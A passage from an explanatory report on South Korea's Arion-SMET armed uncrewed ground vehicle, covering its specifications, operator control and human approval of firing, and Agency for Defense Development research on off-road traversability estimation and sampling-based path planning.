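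Timing may explain the vehicle's low allocation better than immature technology, which is Kim Yun-ho's explanation for the low allocations for Korean uncrewed systems. The vehicle had passed its tests, unlike some of the drones in the same article. The government normally sends its draft budget to the National Assembly at the start of September, so it probably settled the figure before DAPA had a signed contract to pay for.

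Hanwha said it would keep preparing for production despite the cut, and its contract remains in force. But 350 million won will not buy many vehicles. Unless the National Assembly raises the sum, either the first deliveries will be small or DAPA will pay for most of them after 2027. Hanwha also has yet to set up an assembly area for the vehicle at its Changwon plant, which it plans to do next year, Bahk reported.

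Three other countries, Romania, Canada and Finland, have sent Hanwha requests for information about the Arion-SMET. The requests do not commit them to buying the vehicle, but Hanwha has demonstrated it in Romania.

### What the Arion-SMET can do

The production model has a motor for each of its six wheels, airless tyres that keep rolling after a bullet hits them, and room for add-on armour. It can turn on the spot. Its weapon station carries a 7.62-mm machine gun, with a daylight camera that can see up to 5 km and a thermal camera that can see up to 3 km at night. The table uses figures from the company, DAPA and press reports to show how Hanwha's design has changed.

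| | Prototype, 2019–2020 | Prototype, 2021 | Production model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Payload | 160–200 kg | 500 kg | 450 kg |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 40 km/h | 43, 50 or 60 km/h |
| Range on one charge | About 25 km | 100 km | Over 90 km |
| Remote-control distance | About 1 km | Not reported | Over 10 km |

Reports give three different top speeds for the production model. Lee Seung-yong gave 43 km/h on the day DAPA chose the vehicle. Choi Ran, reporting from an exhibition in August, gave 50 km/h on paved roads. Jeong So-hee (2026), reporting from the same exhibition in *'K-국방의 힘' 한화에어로스페이스, 軍 다목적무인차량 표준 '아리온스멧'*, gave about 60 km/h, and Hanwha gave Bahk the same figure in September. Load and road surface might account for the differences, but none of the reports explains them. Cross-country speed would matter more to infantry, and the only figure for it is DAPA's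 20 km/h for the 2021 prototype.

Jeong So-hee also reported that the vehicle can operate for about 100 hours on one charge. With a range of a little over 90 km, it would have to average less than 1 km/h to last that long. It must therefore spend most of those 100 hours parked and watching, a plausible job on a guarded border.

An operator can steer the Arion-SMET from more than 10 km away, presumably with a clear radio path. The vehicle can also follow a soldier or another vehicle, adjusting its following distance to their speed. It can drive between points marked on a map, or the operator can give it only a destination. In that last mode, according to Choi Ran, it uses an existing route, so it does not have to work out which ground it can cross.

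The vehicle warns the operator as the radio signal weakens, and if it loses the link, it drives itself back along the route it came by. This is a sensible design, since ground the vehicle has just crossed is probably still passable. It could go wrong if something has since blocked the route, or if an enemy saw the vehicle arrive and is waiting for it to return.

In September Hanwha showed reporters a supply run. An employee loaded the vehicle and pressed a button on its side, and it drove itself to a preset destination. Hanwha also says the vehicle went through the military's selection tests without a single mechanical failure. That is good evidence of a sturdy chassis, but it doesn't show whether the vehicle needs frequent help with its driving.

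### Who decides to fire

Hanwha's software can detect and follow targets, but the company's Park Mae-hun told Bahk that the operator must decide whether to fire. Park added that when identification relies on video, a human has to verify the software's recommendation before anyone treats a target as hostile and opens fire.

Descriptions of Hanwha's earlier vehicles were less clear. An wrote in 2020 that the four-wheeled prototype could detect enemy gunfire and turn its gun towards the source to counterattack. Woo wrote a year later that the six-wheeled prototype could detect gunfire and then aim and attack autonomously. Hanwha may have tightened its policy since, but more likely the earlier vehicles aimed by themselves while a person fired, and the articles did not distinguish the two steps. Park's 2026 statement is a company's account of its product. The army's rules for using the weapon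 would settle the matter, but they do not appear to be public.

The software has also made the steps before the decision much faster. Hanwha's Park Byung-ho said in August that it now takes about five seconds to search for a target, track it, assess it and prompt the user to fire, down from about 30. Park said in Korean that the system gives the user an "order to fire" (사격 명령). This may have been loose wording at a seminar, but a prompt that reads as an order could discourage the user from making an independent check.

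The five seconds end when the prompt appears, so they do not include the time the operator takes to verify the target. Faster software could give the operator more time to look, but it could also create pressure to answer just as quickly, particularly if the enemy is already shooting. Hanwha has not said how long operators take, how often they reject a target, or how often the software marks the wrong thing. Without those numbers, it is impossible to tell whether operators check targets carefully or approve them by reflex. People who supervise a machine that is usually right tend to stop questioning it, so even a low software error rate would not show that the checks are careful.

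The operator's view matters just as much. A camera that detects a moving figure at 5 km will not show at that distance whether the figure is carrying a rifle or a spade. The picture is much better within the 7.62-mm machine gun's effective range of about a kilometre. But the operator may be 10 km away, relying on a video link that hills, weather or jamming can degrade, with no other view of the scene unless soldiers or drones are nearby. Hanwha has not described what the vehicle does if the picture breaks up after the operator has approved a target.

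The operator may also be busy. The Arion-SMET's EasyGO function lets a remote operator quickly hand over the driving to the vehicle to watch or shoot. That should improve the operator's check of targets, as long as the vehicle can be trusted to drive itself at that moment. If the army later has one person supervise several vehicles so that it needs fewer soldiers, each target will get less attention.

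DAPA plans more automation against drones. In 2024 it approved a two-year pilot project for an uncrewed air-defence vehicle for the Marine Corps, with a 40-mm weapon meant to detect, track and destroy intruding drones automatically. Mistaking a bird for a drone does far less harm than mistaking a farmer for a soldier, so the case for letting software act quickly is stronger here. Arthur does not say whether a person would have to approve each shot.

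## Research on driving without roads

The Arion-SMET drives itself along existing routes, and DAPA has reported self-driving by the reconnaissance vehicle only on unpaved and mountain roads. Finding a way across open ground is harder. ADD's engineers described their work on this problem in robotics papers between late 2021 and 2023. Of the five discussed here, Junwon Seo is the first author of three and Taekyung Kim of two. Most of the driving in them was in a simulator, and ADD does not appear to have said whether the reconnaissance vehicle uses any of the methods.

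### Why open ground is harder than a street

On a street, lane markings and kerbs show a car where it may go. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *STONE Dataset*, a collection of off-road recordings from Seoul National University, point out that open ground has no such boundaries and that soil, gravel and plants can shift under a vehicle. The type of terrain also doesn't always show whether a vehicle can cross it. In one of their scenes, low plants and a dense bush both count as vegetation, but a vehicle can drive over only the plants.

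Tall grass is a particular problem. A laser scanner gets reflections from the blades at the same height as from a rock, so grass can look like an obstacle, and it can also hide a real one.

Slopes and mud are also difficult because their effect depends on the vehicle. *ScaTE*, one of the ADD papers, lists engine and transmission, weight, wheels and shock absorbers among the factors that determine what a vehicle can cross. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) adds that the steepness, roughness and hardness of the ground change how a vehicle responds to its controls. Firm dirt and deep mud can have the same shape, so a sensor that measures only shape cannot tell them apart.

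Off-road driving software works in four steps. It senses the surroundings and estimates traversability, meaning whether the vehicle can cross each patch of ground and how difficult or risky that would be. It then predicts how the vehicle would move under different commands and chooses a path. ADD's controllers repeat this choice ten times a second.

For sensing, ADD's engineers rely mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and on cameras, which add colour and texture. An inertial sensor records jolts, but only once the wheels have reached the bump. Park and colleagues tested several combinations of sensors and scored each system by how well its map of driveable ground overlapped with the correct one. The best camera-only system scored 27.3 per cent, the best lidar-only system 38.1 per cent, and the best system using both 39.6 per cent. The researchers had generated the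 correct maps from lidar scans, which probably favoured lidar, but all these scores are low and the estimates are still far from reliable.

### Learning from the vehicle's own drives

People can teach software to recognise driveable ground by marking it in thousands of images, but they would have to repeat this for each new season or landscape. ADD instead lets the vehicle produce the labels. Any ground it has crossed must be driveable, at least for that vehicle.

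Seo, Sim and Shim (2023), in *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only*, applied this to about 20,000 images from a vehicle with a camera and lidar. For each image, their software worked out where the wheels went over the following ten seconds and projected those positions onto the image. It labelled the pixels between the wheel tracks as driveable and left the rest unlabelled, because the ground beside the tracks might be just as driveable.

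Some of the later wheel positions are hidden behind a tree or a bank when the camera takes the picture. Without a correction, the software would label the tree as driveable. It therefore compares each wheel position with the lidar measurements and discards any that lie behind a nearer object. Leaving out this check raised the share of undriveable pixels that the system accepted as driveable from 4.6 to 8.7 per cent.

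The labels contain no examples of bad ground because the vehicle is never deliberately driven into hazards such as ditches, so a network can get a perfect score in training by classing everything as driveable. To prevent this, the engineers made the network sort the unlabelled pixels into 256 groups of equal size, which forced it to distinguish between them. Ground resembling the wheel tracks is then placed close to the driven examples and gets a high score, while trees and rocks are placed further away. When the engineers left the unlabelled pixels out of training, the network did no better than guessing.

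The team measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen driveable pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen undriveable one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. For the test, an expert labelled 300 images in each of five conditions (paved, unpaved, snowy, rainy and night). On unpaved ground, ADD's method scored 0.981, compared with 0.973 for a network trained on about 1,000 of the team's own hand-labelled images and 0.844 for an earlier self-taught method. In snow, the three scored 0.977, 0.759 and 0.812 respectively.

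The gap in snow overstates the advantage of ADD's method, which had learned from snowy drives. The network trained on hand-labelled images had not been trained on the team's snowy scenes, because those images came only from the paved and unpaved sets. Adding two public datasets to its training images raised its score in snow to 0.946. The result is good evidence that self-labelling lets a network learn a new condition with little effort, but it does not show that the method works in conditions absent from its training data. On a public American off-road dataset, a network trained on that dataset's own human labels scored 0.981, compared with 0.904 for ADD's method.

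The test also used only images, and no vehicle drove using the estimates. An error rate of 4.6 per cent may be harmless if the wrong pixels are scattered along the edge of a bush, but disastrous if they cover a ditch.

### The same ground for different vehicles

Classifying ground only as driveable or not is too crude for choosing between two rough routes. *ScaTE* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to estimate from lidar how hard the ground would push on each wheel, and whether the ground was similar enough to that covered in earlier drives for the estimate to be trustworthy. A path planner could then avoid unfamiliar ground and pick the gentlest route across the rest.

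The researchers tested the method in a commercial vehicle simulator with a compact car, an SUV and a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, each trained on its own simulated drives. On the same course, the six-wheeler drove straight over bumps that the other two drove around. When the researchers removed the check for unfamiliar ground, the compact car failed to avoid bushes. When they removed the estimate of wheel forces instead, it hit the rough bumps head-on and overturned.

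The team also collected data with a real tracked vehicle on a mountain trail. On this data, ScaTE separated driveable from undriveable points with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.914 for the best of three other methods. However, the team left doubtful points, where a vehicle most needs help, out of the scoring. They also planned paths through the recorded scenes, but the vehicle did not drive them.

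### Predicting how the vehicle will move

Even with a good map of the ground, software can fail to predict that a vehicle will slide instead of turning. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, trained five small neural networks on the same driving data to predict a vehicle's forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The networks started from different random values but made similar predictions where they had plenty of data, so disagreement between them was a sign that the vehicle was moving in a way the data covered poorly.

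During training, the controller chose manoeuvres on which the networks disagreed, because it would learn the most from them, but after training it avoided them. The engineers tested this avoidance with a simulated Land Rover on a course with bumps and rough ground. A controller that ignored uncertainty drove over large bumps and eventually rolled the vehicle. One that penalised very uncertain moves as heavily as a collision slowed down and took a detour, and the vehicle's peak roll acceleration was 40 per cent lower.

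The engineers gave the software a height map and the positions of the trees and bushes, so this test covered motion prediction but not sensing. According to an appendix, the method also worked on ADD's real off-road test vehicles with lidar, but the appendix contains no figures, only a reference to the project's website.

### Choosing a path by sampling

ADD's path planners use model predictive path integral control. The software makes thousands of random variations of its previous plan, each a sequence of steering and speed commands for the next few seconds. It uses the motion model to simulate where each sequence would take the vehicle, then adds up penalties for events such as hitting something, crossing rough ground or driving too slowly. The total is the sequence's cost, S.

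The software averages the commands from all the sequences instead of using only the one with the lowest S. It weights each sequence in proportion to exp(−S/λ) and scales the weights to add up to 1. The setting λ determines how strongly the average favours sequences with low S.

Suppose three sequences have costs of 2, 3 and 6 and begin with steering angles of 10, −5 and 20 degrees. With λ = 1, their weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The weighted average is 0.72 × 10 − 0.27 × 5 + 0.01 × 20, or about 6 degrees. The third sequence has little effect because its cost is high. With λ = 15, the weights would be 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28, and the average would rise to nearly 8 degrees because the third sequence would have much more influence.

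The vehicle carries out only the first command of the averaged plan, and a tenth of a second later the software plans again. The method works with almost any penalty, including one that jumps suddenly when the vehicle touches a tree, which many other planning methods cannot handle. However, if swerving left and swerving right round a tree have equally low penalties, averaging the two can produce a plan that leads straight into it. Sampling around the previous plan reduces this risk, because once the plan favours one side, most of the good variations do too.

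Random sampling also makes the steering jerky. Kim, Park and colleagues (2021) reduced this in *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* by sampling how fast the commands change instead of the commands themselves, and by penalising abrupt changes. They tested their method with a simulated Volvo XC90 on a copy of a German kart track, using 10,000 samples and looking four seconds ahead. At a target speed of 40 km/h, the standard method and two versions with smoothing filters all failed by the third of six corners. ADD's version completed every lap, although some corners were slippery.

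A kart track has known edges and no rocks, so this was a test of steering. Looking four seconds ahead covers only about 44 metres at that speed. A vehicle that plans only that far ahead could drive into a dead-end valley unless another program plans the overall route. The XAV's simpler method could get stuck in a similar way.

*Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) still builds on the technique but states that it depends heavily on an accurate motion model, which is hard to obtain off-road. If the model mispredicts how the vehicle moves in mud, every simulated sequence has the same error, and taking more samples does not correct it.

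### Putting the steps together

In *METAVerse*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2023) combined a learned map of the ground with ADD's smoother path planner. They gave each patch of ground a penalty based on how much a vehicle shakes vertically there. During driving, their network compares its predictions with the last eight seconds of shaking and adjusts itself before estimating the ground ahead. They trained it on about three hours of driving data.

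On recorded drives, this adjustment and the training that prepared the network for it cut prediction error by 91 per cent on dirt tracks and 28 per cent on grassland, compared with ordinary training. The smaller improvement on grassland is probably because grass hides bumps from the lidar, and recent experience cannot fully make up for that.

The driving test used a simulated Volvo XC90, a different vehicle from the one used to collect the training data. The car had to complete a bumpy course at a target speed of 30 km/h without leaving the track or flipping over. Each method had 15 attempts.

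| Method | Runs completed | Average vertical acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Rules based on height | 7 of 15 | 1.25 m/s² |
| Rules based on slope | 8 of 15 | 1.00 m/s² |
| ADD's earlier method, from ScaTE | 12 of 15 | 0.89 m/s² |
| METAVerse without adjustment on the move | 14 of 15 | 0.87 m/s² |
| METAVerse with adjustment on the move | 15 of 15 | 0.85 m/s² |

The advantage of learning over fixed rules is convincing. The last two rows differ by a single run, which could easily be chance. A second course gives better evidence for adjusting on the move. Over five runs there, adjusting roughly halved the average vertical acceleration, and the vehicle that did not adjust eventually rolled over. But the vehicle had to hit three kinds of unfamiliar bump before it learned which to avoid, which is acceptable for bumps but not for cliffs or deep mud.

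### What combat would add

These experiments tested driving in peaceful conditions. In the 2023 camera study, some images of unpaved ground contain dust and smoke, but the study does not report separate results for them. Thick military smoke can block both cameras and lidar. Radar works better in poor visibility, but none of the five ADD papers uses it.

Jamming could cut off the operator who might otherwise help, and block satellite positioning, which ADD's engineers suggest as one source of the speed measurements for their motion model. It would not directly affect an estimate of the ground made by the vehicle's own sensors. A motion model trained on an intact vehicle would also mispredict how one with a shredded tyre moves, and METAVerse adjusts its estimate of the ground, not its model of the vehicle.

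An enemy would also try to exploit the software. ADD's methods steer the vehicle towards ground that resembles what it has already crossed safely, which could lead it over a mine buried in a smooth track. The simulated courses had trees and bumps but no hostile driver trying to block or ram the vehicle.

The penalties in these tests also did not depend on whether anyone could see the vehicle. A smooth route along a ridge might score better than a rough one behind the ridge, although a scout would usually choose the rough one. Engineers could add a penalty for exposure fairly easily, but the software would then need a good estimate of where the enemy was.

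### Newer work at ADD and elsewhere

ADD was still funding research in this field in 2024, when it supported *Uncertainty-aware Semantic Mapping in Off-road Environments with Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, which describes a way to combine uncertain observations into a map. Dempster-Shafer theory lets the software record that the contents of a patch of ground are unknown, instead of dividing all confidence between grass, rock and the other options. It is unclear how far ADD has taken the paper's methods since then.

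The Seoul National University team, which cites ADD's papers, has built on the idea of learning from a vehicle's own drives. The team measured the height, slope and roughness of the ground its tracked robot had crossed. Its software then marked other ground with similar measurements as potentially driveable, so one drive produced labels for a much wider area. The team recorded more than 50,000 frames on farmland, mountains, lakesides and construction sites around Seoul. The recordings include night drives but no snow, rain or fog, so ADD's 2023 images cover harder weather conditions.

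Real-world driving has also become faster. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck from the University of Texas and the US Army Research Laboratory that drives itself off-road at 22 to 36 km/h using only onboard sensors and computers. This is close to the speed of ADD's simulated tests, but a rollover is far less serious in a model truck than in a two-tonne vehicle carrying a machine gun.

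A laboratory at KAIST, a science and technology university, has completed a project on off-road self-driving with Hanwha, according to KAIST SGVR Lab's *Our Lab Successfully Completes A Project with Hanwha Aerospace*. The laboratory developed software to plan paths suited to the terrain, explore unfamiliar ground and avoid moving obstacles, which ADD's five papers did not test. It demonstrated the results at Hanwha's Boeun plant, but its announcement gives no speeds, distances or failure rates. The announcement also does not mention ADD, so the project appears to be the company's own research.

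The defence ministry opened a centre with Ajou University at Pangyo, south of Seoul, on 12 October 2026 to train humanoid and multi-legged robots for dangerous work such as clearing mines. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) does not mention any role for ADD.
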